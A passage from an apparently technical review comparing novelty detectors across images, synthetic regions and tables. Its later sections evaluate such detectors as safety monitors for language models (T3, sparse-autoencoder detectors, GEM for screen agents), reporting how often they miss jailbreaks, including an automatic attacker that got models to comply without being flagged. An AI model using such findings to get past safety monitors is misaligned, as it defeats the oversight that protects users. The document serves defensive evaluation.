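The names come from research on evaluating image generators. "Density" here is a count, not a probability density. Precision indicates only whether density is above zero, and coverage indicates only whether recall is above zero.

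Take the familiar points 1, 2, 3 and 7 as the reference set, with $k = 1$. The balls around 1, 2 and 3 have a radius of 1. The ball around 7 has a radius of 4, because its nearest neighbour is at 3. Now test a batch of four inputs, 2.3, 3.4, 12 and 12.5, and then test the same batch without 12.5:

| Input | Radius of its own ball | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
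| 2.3 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3.4 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 12, with 12.5 in the batch | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12, without 12.5 | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The input 2.3 lies inside the balls around 2 and 3, so its density is 2/4. The input 12 lies outside every reference ball. When the batch also contains 12.5, the ball around 12 is small and contains no reference point. If 12.5 is removed, the nearest neighbour of 12 in the batch is 3.4, so the ball around 12 grows large enough to contain the reference point at 7.

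Ganguly and colleagues split the ordinary images into thirds. The first is the reference set. The second serves as a test batch with no novel images, and they fit the KDE, one-class SVM and GMM to its measures. They mix the third with novel images for the final test. The embeddings come from three pretrained encoders: CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and ViT-MSN and DINOv2, which were trained on images alone. The measures are computed separately for each encoder, which gives only twelve numbers per image. Ganguly and colleagues mention tuning the detectors but do not list the settings they tried.

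### Results on photographs and scans

The table gives the AUROC over ten random seeds. The medical images are knee scans from two public collections, FastMRI and the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), recorded with different scanner settings.

| Ordinary → novel | One-class SVM | KDE | GMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.9729 ± 0.0055 | 0.9481 ± 0.0122 | 0.9763 ± 0.0015 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 1.0000 | 0.9975 ± 0.0006 | 1.0000 |
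| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.9984 ± 0.0005 | 0.9837 ± 0.0207 | 0.9949 ± 0.0048 |
| FastMRI → OAI, without fat suppression | 1.0000 | 0.9797 ± 0.0563 | 0.9995 ± 0.0013 |
| FastMRI → OAI T1, with fat suppression | 1.0000 | 0.9598 ± 0.0784 | 0.9991 ± 0.0016 |
| FastMRI → OAI MPR, with fat suppression | 1.0000 | 0.9599 ± 0.0786 | 0.9991 ± 0.0017 |

KDE comes last in every row. The SVM and the GMM are too close to separate, and on CIFAR-100 their order depends on the measure. The GMM has the higher AUROC, but the SVM has the lower FPR@95. With novel images as the positive class, FPR@95 is 9.1% for the SVM, 9.7% for the GMM and 18.2% for KDE.

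On the scans, KDE's FPR@95 for the two fat-suppressed pairs averages 20%, with a spread of 39 points. Ten runs would give almost exactly these figures if KDE failed nearly completely in two of them and worked nearly perfectly in the other eight. The AUROC figures fit the same pattern, with two runs at about 0.8 and the rest at 1. For the scans without fat suppression, one bad run in ten would be enough to explain the figures. A developer who fitted KDE once would probably get an excellent detector but might get a useless one.

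Ganguly and colleagues observe that KDE performs poorly when the density changes sharply, and Forte's measures are prone to this. Each is a count or a yes-or-no value, so ordinary images cluster at particular values with gaps between them. A GMM component can have a narrow spread in one measure and a wide spread in another, while KDE in its usual form uses the same bandwidth for every training point. That difference doesn't fully explain the result, because the SVM also uses a single kernel width and did well.

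The encoder affected accuracy more than the detector did. On CIFAR-100, the three detectors' AUROCs differed by less than 0.03. When Ganguly and colleagues replaced the encoders with DeiT, an image network trained with labels, the AUROC was 0.871 for the base version and 0.826 for the tiny one. In another test, where the novel images showed different kinds of vehicle from the ordinary ones, the GMM's AUROC ranged from 0.826 with ViT-MSN alone to 0.914 with CLIP and DINOv2 together.

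### What the batch contributes

Forte does not score each image independently, because recall and coverage use the other inputs in the batch. The paper's appendix contains an attempted proof that all four measures are close to zero for distant novel inputs, but the proof sets the radius of the test image's ball using its neighbours in the reference set. With that definition, recall equals $k/m$ and coverage equals 1 for every input. The two measures are informative only because the algorithm takes the radius from the batch instead.

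Part of Forte's advantage may therefore come from novel images that resemble one another. In a test on artificial pictures of golden retrievers, generated from only the name of the breed, detectors fitted directly to CLIP embeddings reached an AUROC of 0.757, while Forte with the GMM reached 0.983. Those pictures were also the least varied of any set, so they had close neighbours in the batch and small balls, like 12 and 12.5 above. A detector that scores each embedding separately cannot use this information.

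Ganguly and colleagues reply that in practice people usually test a mixture of ordinary and novel data. This is reasonable for a hospital that receives a whole set of scans from a new machine, but less convincing for a service where one request in a thousand is novel, because a lone novel input gets a large ball. Its precision and density would still be zero, and the detector might flag it on those alone, but the published results do not show whether it would.

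The size of the batch matters too. For ordinary inputs, recall averages about $k/n$, so it is a hundred times higher in a batch of 100 than in a batch of 10,000. Coverage is zero only if an input's $k$ nearest neighbours, counting both sets together, all belong to the batch. The probability of this is roughly

$$\left(\frac{n}{n+m}\right)^k.$$

With $k = 5$, that is 3% when the batch and the reference set are equally large, and 62% when the batch is ten times larger. A detector fitted to batches of one size could raise false alarms on batches of another size.

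Forte also loses most of a small mixture's computational advantage, because computing its measures requires finding the reference images close to the input. A direct search takes as many multiplications as KDE on the embeddings themselves, and each additional encoder needs its own search.

### Regions with known boundaries

In image tests, the true boundary of the ordinary data is unknown. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* by drawing the ordinary data from regions they had defined themselves. Their aim is to describe, from recorded data, the conditions under which an automated system such as an aircraft's collision-avoidance system may operate. Their method, autoSAFE, also adds up kernels placed on training points, and they used the standard detectors as baselines.

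Each detector learned from 1,000 points spread evenly over the region, then scored 100,000 points spread evenly over a box twice as wide as the original in every direction. The accuracy measure is the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Precision here is the share of accepted points that lie inside the region, and recall is the share of the region's points that the detector accepts. A detector that guesses at random has an AUPR of about the share of test points inside the region. The second column lists this share, calculated from the regions' definitions.

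| Region | Chance level | GMM | KDE | One-class SVM | Convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one corner cut off | 0.19 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Ring | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.817 | 0.901 |
| Two separate discs | 0.04 | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.482 |
| Banana (a thick curved band) | 0.04 | 0.983 | 0.986 | 0.337 | 0.332 |
| Five-dimensional ball and cube, cut by a plane | 0.02 | 0.882 | 0.692 | 0.868 | 0.632 |

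The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains the training points. It does badly on the banana-shaped data because about two thirds of the hull is the empty space inside the curve. The SVM scores almost the same on this data, although its boundary should be able to bend.

All the figures come from a single random seed, so differences in the third decimal place mean little. The test also suits density-based detectors because the novel points are spread evenly, which is the assumption behind treating low density as a sign of novelty.

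### Does the selection rule explain the SVM's failure?

Christensen and colleagues chose every detector's settings from the training points alone:

| Detector | Candidates | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| GMM | 1, 2, 4 or 8 components | lowest BIC |
| KDE | Scott's rule, Silverman's rule, or a bandwidth of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5 | highest likelihood of the training points |
| One-class SVM | $\nu$ of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1; $\gamma$ of 1, 10 or scikit-learn's "scale" default | largest average margin, $f(x) - \rho$, over the training points |

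The SVM's rule favors a large average margin, which can lead to too wide a kernel. With a narrow kernel, $f$ is close to $\rho$ at every training point, so the average margin is almost zero. The margin becomes large when the kernel is about as wide as a whole cluster, because $f$ then forms one hill that rises well above the boundary in the middle. This is harmless for a disc or a square, whose middle is full of ordinary points, but with a ring or a banana the hill also covers the empty space inside the curve, where the SVM can then mistake outliers for ordinary points.

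We can check this on the ring, which runs from a radius of 1 to a radius of 4. Suppose a detector simply ranks inputs by their distance from the centre, so that the hole comes first. When it has accepted everything within a radius $r$, its precision is $(r^2-1)/r^2$. Writing $s = r^2$ and averaging over the ring gives

$$\text{AUPR} = \frac{1}{15}\int_1^{16}\left(1-\frac1s\right)ds = 1-\frac{\ln 16}{15} = 0.815.$$

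The SVM scored 0.817, while KDE scored 0.995 on the same points. The SVM had almost certainly learned a single peak centred on the hole, and so ranked the most clearly novel points inside the ring as the most ordinary. A one-class SVM with a narrow enough kernel behaves like KDE, so it could have fitted the ring too. The selection rule is therefore the likely cause of the failures on both the ring and the banana, and the score of 0.337 is weak evidence of what a sensibly tuned SVM would achieve.

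KDE's low score in five dimensions has a similar weakness. Its bandwidth rule used the likelihood of the training points without leaving each one out, so every point's own kernel raised its estimated density. In five dimensions with a bandwidth of 0.05, that kernel alone gives a density of 32. The true density inside the region is about 0.05 if the coordinates run from −1 to 1, as in most of the study's synthetic tests. The rule therefore has to choose a bandwidth of 0.05, the narrowest candidate.

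Neighbouring training points in this region are typically six or seven such bandwidths apart, so KDE's density estimate depends almost entirely on the distance to the nearest training point, which is noisy. A baseline that used the distance to the fifth nearest point scored 0.854, against KDE's 0.692. The curse of dimensionality may explain some of the gap, but selecting the bandwidth by leave-one-out likelihood would have given a wider one and probably narrowed the gap.

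### KDE and a single Gaussian on a simulated lander

*OOD-RL-Bench* compares KDE with the Mahalanobis distance (the score of a single Gaussian) on faults in a simulated spacecraft landing. It does not include the SVM or a mixture of several Gaussians. The inputs have eight dimensions: the lander's position and velocity (two numbers each), its tilt, its rate of rotation, and two flags showing whether each leg touches the ground. All detectors learned from 30 normal flights of up to 500 steps. The tests introduced one of nine faults a third of the way through each flight, with 20 flights per fault.

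The scores of normal flights change as the lander descends, so a detector could look accurate just because it gives later steps higher scores. The benchmark therefore compares each step after the fault with the same step of a normal flight.

| Average over nine faults | KDE | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.730 | 0.649 |
| FPR@95, faults as positive | 61% | 74% |
| Steps from fault to first alarm | 163 | 109 |

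KDE ranked the steps better on average than the Mahalanobis distance, probably because the data don't fit a Gaussian's single elliptical peak. States in the air and on the ground form separate groups, and the leg flags take only the values 0 and 1. The two detectors were close when a fault moved the lander into plainly unfamiliar states. When the sensors suddenly switched to a different range of readings, KDE's AUROC was 0.997 and the Mahalanobis distance's was 0.981. With a thruster stuck in one position, the figures were 0.919 and 0.889.

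The Mahalanobis detector nevertheless raised its alarms earlier. Some of those may have been false alarms that happened to come after the fault. On normal flights, its scores tended to rise over time, while KDE's tended to fall. Rising scores cross a threshold sooner whether or not anything has gone wrong. The thresholds also differ in how strict they are in practice, so the detection delays don't reliably show which score is better.

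Neither detector led the benchmark. A model that predicted the next state from the current state and action had an average AUROC of 0.874, and a detector using statistics from short stretches of flight had 0.839. When the fault was a delay in the readings, every reading was still a normal state, so no detector that scores states one at a time can recognise the fault reliably. In such cases a better choice of input helps more than a better density estimate. The study covers only one simulator and does not report KDE's bandwidth.

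### Tables of measurements

The broadest comparison of all three detectors on ordinary tabular data is still the one by Marques and colleagues, described under settings. On average, the GMM came first, the one-class SVM (in its SVDD form) second and KDE third. About half of KDE's shortfall came from four datasets on which it apparently failed numerically. These averages depend on which datasets the researchers collected.

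In *MacrOData*, Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) examined ADBench, the usual benchmark for outlier detection in tables. Across its 57 datasets, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour is almost as accurate as recent neural methods. They traced this result to the kind of outlier ADBench contains. Two of the strongest neural methods model outliers as ordinary data with extra Gaussian noise in every feature, and their success suggests that many of ADBench's outliers have this form. Nearly half of the datasets have fewer than 20 features, some are near-duplicates of one another, and some are so easy that most methods exceed an AUROC of 0.9.

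A benchmark dominated by noisy, spread-out outliers favours any detector that treats distance from the data as novelty. It includes few of the novel inputs that a density threshold misses, such as those that vary less than ordinary inputs. Modelling correlations between features also improves scores little on such a benchmark, although this is where a full-covariance Gaussian has an advantage over a detector that uses the same bandwidth in every direction.

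Ding and colleagues replaced it with 2,446 datasets. In 790 of them, the outliers are real faults, frauds and similar events. Another 856 are classification datasets in which one class is treated as ordinary and the others as novel, and the remaining 800 are synthetic. The training portions contain only ordinary data, so they are suitable for novelty detectors. The large number of datasets should make it possible to distinguish real differences between detectors from those caused by the choice of datasets.

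### Which ranking holds?

This table shows how far each detector scored below the best of the three. For rows that cover several tests, it gives the largest gap.

| Comparison | Measure | GMM | One-class SVM | KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forte, photographs | AUROC | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| Forte, knee scans | AUROC | 0.001 | 0 | 0.040 |
| Synthetic regions, two dimensions | AUPR | 0.003 | 0.649 | 0.003 |
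| Synthetic region, five dimensions | AUPR | 0 | 0.014 | 0.190 |
| Marques and colleagues, average over tables | AUROC | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The GMM ranked at or near the top in all of these studies, the only result that held across their different data and ways of choosing settings. A mixture can adapt its shape to each part of the data, and BIC can select its settings without novel examples, which works well in a few dimensions. However, on one of the network traffic datasets described under costs, a mixture fitted to compressed features without tuning its bandwidth was far less accurate than the SVM.

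The ranking of KDE and the SVM is much less stable. KDE was better on the ring and the banana, and the SVM was better in five dimensions and on Forte's measures. When Morningstar and colleagues fitted both to statistics from the same generative models, each was better on two of four image pairs, and the SVM led by only 0.002 on one of its two. Poor selection rules probably caused the largest gaps in both directions, so this evidence doesn't show that either detector is generally more accurate.

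Marszałek, Tabor and Śmieja (2026), in *In-Context Density Estimation for Tabular Data*, remove the need to choose a bandwidth or number of components. They trained a neural network once on synthetic datasets whose exact densities were known. Given a new table, the network estimates the relative density of any input in a single pass. They found it competitive with the strongest specialised methods for both outlier and OOD detection. Its training tables had 2 to 50 features, so embeddings with hundreds of dimensions are outside its training range.

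The evidence for the GMM is similarly limited because it comes from data with few dimensions. The detectors in Forte used a handful of measures per encoder, and the synthetic regions had at most five dimensions. In such data, a mixture with full covariances has few parameters to estimate and is unlikely to collapse. The same mixture would need millions of parameters if fitted directly to 1,024-dimensional embeddings, and its lead over simpler detectors could easily disappear.

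## How well do these detectors flag unsafe or unfamiliar inputs to language models?

These detectors recognise text from unfamiliar sources well. But they often miss harmful requests written in ordinary language, and they flag harmless text that is unlike their training data. Developers who have labelled examples of the harm they want to catch do much better with a simple classifier.

### Modelling safe text only

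Developers usually screen the prompts sent to a language model with a classifier trained on examples of harmful text. Such a classifier can miss attacks unlike those examples, and attackers keep inventing new methods. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) propose fitting a detector only to safe prompts and flagging whatever departs from them. They expect this to catch new attacks because they think an attack must deviate from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses.

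The main objection to using these detectors for safety is that even an accurate density estimate measures how unusual an input is, not whether it is harmful. A harmless question about medieval Icelandic law can cause a false alarm because it is unusual, while a plainly worded request for help with a fraud can get through because it reads like any other request.

Suppose that 100 of 100,000 prompts are harmful and another 2,000 are harmless but unlike anything in the training data. A perfect novelty detector would flag all 2,000. Even if every harmful prompt were also unfamiliar, only 100 of its 2,100 alerts, or about 5%, would be for harmful prompts.

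### Twelve numbers for each prompt

The T3 detector applies Forte's method to text. Three text encoders each turn a prompt into an embedding, and for each embedding T3 calculates the four nearest-neighbour measures described in the previous section. T3 then fits a GMM or a one-class SVM to the resulting twelve numbers for each safe prompt. For the GMM, it uses BIC to choose the number of components, from 1 to 64. In the toxicity and jailbreak tests, the safe data were about 40,000 prompts from public collections of instructions and conversations for AI assistants.

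Ganguly and colleagues define FPR@95 as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones, but the figures they report are almost certainly the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones. In a test with 1,500 safe prompts and 600 harmful ones, T3's two results were 22.17% and 25.17%. These correspond to 133 and 151 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives either figure. The table below therefore treats FPR@95 as the share of harmful prompts missed.

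The jailbreak tests contain harmful requests, some disguised to get past a model's safety training. OR-Bench measures over-refusal and includes both harmful prompts and safe ones that models tend to refuse by mistake.

| Test | Type | AUROC, GMM | AUROC, SVM | Harmful prompts missed, GMM | Harmful prompts missed, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | toxicity | 0.925 | 0.968 | 21% | 17% |
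| Davidson | toxicity | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| HASOC | toxicity | 0.920 | 0.963 | 20% | 19% |
| HatEval | toxicity | 0.981 | 0.990 | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| OffensEval | toxicity | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| RealToxicityPrompts | toxicity | 0.928 | 0.968 | 18% | 17% |
| AdvBench | jailbreak | 0.968 | 0.958 | 16% | 17% |
| BeaverTails | jailbreak | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78% | 88% |
| HarmBench | jailbreak | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67% | 59% |
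| JailbreakBench | jailbreak | 0.759 | 0.862 | 54% | 45% |
| MaliciousInstruct | jailbreak | 0.828 | 0.759 | 59% | 68% |
| XSTest | jailbreak | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81% | 88% |
| OR-Bench | over-refusal | 0.911 | 0.934 | 22% | 25% |

The SVM did better on all six toxicity tests, and the GMM did better on four of the six jailbreak tests. On OR-Bench, the SVM had the higher AUROC but missed more harmful prompts.

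T3 beat most existing safety classifiers on toxicity. The exception was Perspective API, a commercial classifier, which did slightly better on CivilComments, with an AUROC of 0.971 and a miss rate of 14%. The paper's headline comparison omits Perspective and gives the best competitor's FPR@95 on the Davidson test as 61.7%, but Perspective's was 10.7%. T3's 3.5% is still lower, but by a factor of about 3 rather than 18.

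On the jailbreak tests, T3 had the highest AUROC only on AdvBench and JailbreakBench. On BeaverTails, a small safety classifier called DuoGuard reached 0.853, compared with 0.728 for the better version of T3.

For OR-Bench, Ganguly and colleagues fitted T3 to 3,500 safe prompts from OR-Bench, which included many harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A T3 fitted only to general instructions might flag many more of these. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, missed fewer harmful prompts than T3 on this test (15%), but its AUROC was lower (0.891).

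### Harmful text or a different source?

T3's toxicity results may depend heavily on where the texts came from. In each test, the harmful examples came from the benchmark and the safe ones from the held-out assistant prompts. HatEval, for example, consists of Twitter posts, and a detector can separate tweets from assistant prompts without detecting hate speech. A fairer test would include harmless tweets, which T3 might also flag.

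The jailbreak results fit this explanation. Harmful requests in BeaverTails and XSTest have much the same form as ordinary requests, and T3 did poorly on both. AdvBench is an exception, possibly because its requests resemble one another, which makes them easier to detect with measures that compare prompts within a batch.

The same doubt applies to the tests in specialised fields. After training on general prompts, T3 reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.998 on harmful prompts about code, cybersecurity, education, human resources and social media. But harmless questions about code also differ from general prompts, so these scores may partly reflect the change of topic. When Ganguly and colleagues used mathematics problems as the ordinary data and topics such as philosophy or cooking as the novel data, nearly every method separated them extremely well.

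In a test on WildGuardMix, another collection of harmful and disguised prompts, a prompt counted as harmful if it was labelled either "harmful" or "adversarial". Flagging a harmless request written in the style of an attack therefore counted as a correct detection. On the human-labelled part of this collection, the SVM had an AUROC of 0.888 and the GMM 0.862.

A single Gaussian fitted to the embeddings themselves gives more direct evidence that harmful text is not necessarily atypical. Its AUROC was 0.27 on AdvBench, 0.25 on BeaverTails and 0.22 on MaliciousInstruct, all far below the 0.5 expected by chance. In these tests, the harmful requests usually lay closer to the centre of the safe data than the safe requests did.

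A smaller test favours T3. At a 5% false-alarm rate, both versions of T3 missed only two of 46 harmful requests rewritten to look like innocent study questions. The rewriting evidently left detectable traces in the embeddings, but the safe prompts again came from a separate collection.

T3 failed on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Ganguly and colleagues treated the preferred responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried, including existing safety classifiers, had an AUROC of about 0.5. The two responses in a pair often differ by only a few words. Some preferred responses also contain toxic text, and rejected ones aren't necessarily harmful, so the labels didn't reliably separate safe responses from harmful ones.

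They conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen safe set. It is unclear which sources they used for their own 40,000 safe prompts, because the main text lists three and the appendix adds HH-RLHF as a fourth.

### What the batch and the encoders contribute

Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 without recall and coverage, the two measures that depend on the rest of the batch:

| Measures used | AUROC | FPR@95 |
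|---|---|---|
| Precision and density | 0.949–0.967 | 21–35% |
| Recall and coverage | 0.985–0.999 | 0.1–3.9% |
| All four | 0.997–1.000 | 0.1–1.6% |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the measures that use the batch. Large groups of similar novel inputs probably helped, as in Forte's image tests, so the first row may be a better guide for a service where harmful prompts are rare.

Even the first row may overstate performance. With all four measures, the FPR@95 on RealToxicityPrompts is 1.6% in this experiment but 17% and 18% in the main results, so the experiment evidently used an easier setup.

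Larger encoders made T3 perform worse, whereas Barkley and colleagues found that detection improved as representations scaled up. The table gives averages over the six toxicity tests.

| Encoder | AUROC, GMM | AUROC, SVM | FPR@95, GMM | FPR@95, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three encoders | 0.955 | 0.979 | 12% | 10% |
| 4 billion parameters | 0.784 | 0.902 | 33% | 34% |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.818 | 0.922 | 30% | 31% |

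AUROC may have fallen because a single large encoder replaced the three original ones, leaving four measures per prompt instead of twelve. Changing the encoder affected the results far more than switching between the GMM and the SVM did. The GMM also lost more AUROC than the SVM, so its lead in other studies may not hold with new embeddings.

### Running times

The choice of detector makes little difference to T3's speed. Ganguly and colleagues timed T3 as a check on finished responses, using an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor.

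| Texts per batch | GMM, milliseconds per batch | SVM, milliseconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 16 | 60.1 | 59.8 |
| 32 | 85.3 | 59.8 |
| 64 | 155.8 | 146.5 |

The gap at 32 may be a copying error, because the SVM and DuoGuard each have the same time at 32 as at 16, to a hundredth of a millisecond.

The times are so close because most of the computation happens in the encoders. With twelve numbers per prompt, a mixture of 64 full-covariance components needs about 9,000 multiplications per input, and an SVM with 10,000 support vectors needs 120,000. Each encoder has hundreds of millions of parameters and uses most of them for every token (a word or part of a word). DuoGuard took 41 to 108 milliseconds, which was faster than T3, while two larger safety classifiers took 0.7 to 2.7 seconds.

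T3 can also check a response while the model is still generating it. In a test on a language model with only 125 million parameters, checking every 20 tokens added 1.5% to the time needed for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000.

These tests measured speed, not accuracy, and T3 checked texts in groups of 32. A training batch contained 500 texts, half of the 1,000 safe examples used here. If T3 computes its measures within each group, average recall for ordinary text would be about 16 times as high as in a training batch, and this difference could cause false alarms.

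### Detectors on a model's internal activations

A detector can use a language model's own embeddings instead of separate encoders. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) uses the vector from a middle or later layer at the last token of the model's response. The detector therefore judges a finished response and cannot screen a prompt before the model responds.

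The tests covered six models with between 1.5 and 26 billion parameters. The safe data were about 206,000 responses to mathematics, coding and general questions, along with the safe parts of the test benchmarks and the model's own refusals of attacks. The unsafe data were about 314,000 examples of harmful requests, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. Some safe and unsafe examples came from the same benchmarks, so the detectors had less opportunity to rely on differences between sources than T3 did.

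The study also introduces two detectors based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder converts each vector into a much longer one. Here the longer vector has 16,384 features, but only a few dozen to a few hundred are active for any input. Both detectors then group the safe data into clusters. FreqMask-KM scores an input by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, counting only the features most often active in safe data. LearnedMask-LoRA learns which features matter in each cluster and scores an input by how badly those features reconstruct its original vector.

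Both assume that responses of one kind vary in only a few ways. In five of the models, about 18 to 41 directions accounted for 90% of the variance in a typical cluster. A detector that works within a cluster therefore has far fewer dimensions to model.

The last column of the table shows results for a supervised linear probe, a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe examples. All figures except those in the last row are AUROCs, averaged over the three unsafe categories.

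| Model | Mahalanobis | GMM | One-class SVM | FreqMask-KM | LearnedMask-LoRA | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.780 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.794 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.881 | 0.829 | 0.914 | 0.896 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.937 | 0.912 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.942 | 0.885 | 0.915 | 0.917 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.900 | 0.919 | 0.990 |
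| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.856 | 0.904 | 0.983 |
| Average | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.841 | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.986 |
| Average share of unsafe responses caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | 44% | 56% | 40% | 44% | 57% | 93% |

The new detectors did little better than an ordinary GMM, which also describes the data cluster by cluster. The SVM had the lowest average, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught 69% of Ministral's unsafe responses, more than any other novelty detector. The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of detector. On jailbreak attacks against Llama 3, FreqMask-KM's AUROC ranged from 0.785 to 0.956 depending on the layer.

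Chen and colleagues chose each model's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples. The detectors never trained on those examples, but a developer who has none can't count on matching the published figures. The selected GMMs had diagonal covariances and between 10 and 100 components, and the selected SVMs had $\nu$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

The SVM's selected kernel width varied greatly between models. For Llama 3 and Qwen3, the kernel was so narrow that two typical responses had a similarity of around $10^{-36}$, so the SVM behaved almost like a nearest-neighbour detector. For GPT-oss, the same similarity was about 0.56. A developer with only safe data would have had little reason to choose such different widths.

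### What unsafe examples are worth

The difference in AUROC between the probe and the novelty detectors understates how much the probe helps. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the probe missed 7% of unsafe responses on average, while the GMM missed 44% and the Mahalanobis distance 56%. If a developer has labelled examples of the harm in question, training a probe is clearly the better choice. Running the probe also takes little compute, because it only requires a weighted sum of the features.

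A probe cannot be trained without unsafe examples, so when none are available, a detector that catches about half of unsafe responses may be the best option. The probe was also tested only on kinds of harm represented in its training labels, so its results do not show how well it would handle a new kind. A novelty detector could be most useful for new kinds of harm, but this comparison does not show that it would do better on them than the probe.

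Most developers have examples of some kinds of harm but not others, so they can use the probe to detect known harms and the novelty detector to select unfamiliar responses for review. Chen and colleagues likewise advise against replacing supervised safety systems with novelty detection alone.

They also tested an attacker who adjusted prompts automatically until the model complied. The attacker succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests with Llama 3 and 47 of 50 with Qwen2. FreqMask-KM flagged none of them, although the attacker was not trying to evade it. This counts against the argument that attacks must look atypical, at least for this detector.

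### Unfamiliar but harmless text

Chen and colleagues tested the main objection by adding two kinds of harmless text that were missing from the training data: HellaSwag, a set of everyday situations to complete, and the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. FreqMask-KM's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750, depending on the model. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar safe responses, it flagged 12% to 92% of the unfamiliar harmless ones.

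At that threshold, FreqMask-KM also caught only 0% to 30% of unsafe responses, compared with 26% to 68% in the earlier test. The difference is probably because the earlier test gave each category equal weight, whereas this one pooled all unsafe responses, so the largest category counted most. FreqMask-KM seems to have missed nearly all of that category on some models.

A small number of labels corrected much of this. The researchers labelled 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the unfamiliar harmless data, about 3,100 and 540 examples, and used them with familiar safe data to adjust the scores separately in each cluster. In a cluster $c$, the raw score $s$ becomes

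$$g = a_c\,s + b_c,$$

where $a_c$ and $b_c$ come from a logistic regression on the labelled examples. Clusters with few labels stay close to values fitted to all the clusters together. A single adjustment for all the clusters would not change the ranking.

| Detector | AUROC after adjustment | Unfamiliar harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|
| FreqMask-KM | 0.962–0.986 | 0.2–4.1% |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.976–0.990 | 0–0.7% |
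| GMM | 0.901–0.985 | 0.1–6.8% |
| Supervised probe | 0.953–0.981 | 1.7–7.0% |

The adjustment works because unsafe responses and unfamiliar harmless ones tend to fall in different clusters. Across the six models, half of the unsafe responses fell in two to nine clusters, and half of the unfamiliar harmless ones fell in one to three. These two sets of clusters did not overlap on any model. Lowering the scores in the harmless set therefore removes false alarms without hiding many unsafe responses.

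After this adjustment the detector is partly a classifier, because it uses labels to learn which clusters tend to contain harmful inputs. The labelled harmless examples came from the same two datasets as the test examples. A third kind of harmless text could fall in the clusters associated with harm and cause false alarms again.

### Agents that operate screens

Some applications need a detector that flags unfamiliar inputs, even harmless ones. Agents that operate a phone or computer by looking at the screen can fail badly when an instruction involves an app or function they have never encountered. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a detector for such instructions in *GEM*.

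GEM measures how far the agent's embedding of the screenshot and instruction is from the average embedding of the training data. It fits a one-dimensional Gaussian mixture to these distances and flags an input if its distance is more than a set number of standard deviations from every component's mean. This two-sided test can also flag an input whose distance falls in a gap between components.

GEM reduces the embedding to one distance, so the mixture takes very little compute to fit, but this discards direction. In the earlier motor example, the ordinary reading (2, 2) and the unusual reading (2, −2) are equally far from the mean, so GEM would give them the same score. GEM chooses the number of components by BIC, but its formula counts one parameter per component instead of the usual three (a weight, a mean and a variance). With 10,000 training examples, each extra component adds a penalty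 of 9.2 instead of 27.6, so GEM may select too many components.

The second column below gives accuracy on individual datasets, and the other columns give accuracy for each platform with embeddings from three different models.

| Platform | GEM, by dataset | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OS-Atlas-Base-7B | LLaVA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphone | 99.4% on one, 100% on three | 99.8% | 33.1% | 28.8% |
| Computer | 89.5% and 96.9% | 90.0% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
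| Web browser | 100% on both | 100% | 83.0% | 83.1% |

Accuracy is misleading here because it depends on the mix of ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. Wu and colleagues appear to treat ordinary inputs as the positive class. If so, the precision and recall for the two computer datasets imply that GEM accepted about 44% and 46% of the unfamiliar inputs. Accuracy was still high because most test inputs were ordinary and GEM flagged almost none of these. On the dataset where GEM's accuracy was 89.5%, a simpler detector that used the embedding from the agent's best layer reached 91.2%.

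The choice of model matters even more. With LLaVA 1.5, the results match those of a detector that accepts nearly everything. Accuracy on web pages is 83% only because about that share of the inputs in that test are ordinary.

The perfect scores also call for some caution because the tests compared whole datasets. GEM may have detected differences in how the screenshots were recorded rather than the limits of the agent's abilities.

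GEM added 4.9% to training time and 6.5% to testing time. The agent could send flagged inputs to a larger model in the cloud, which raised the success rate for individual steps by 9.4%. A false alarm adds a request to the larger model, but the user can still complete the task.

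## When is a single Gaussian enough?

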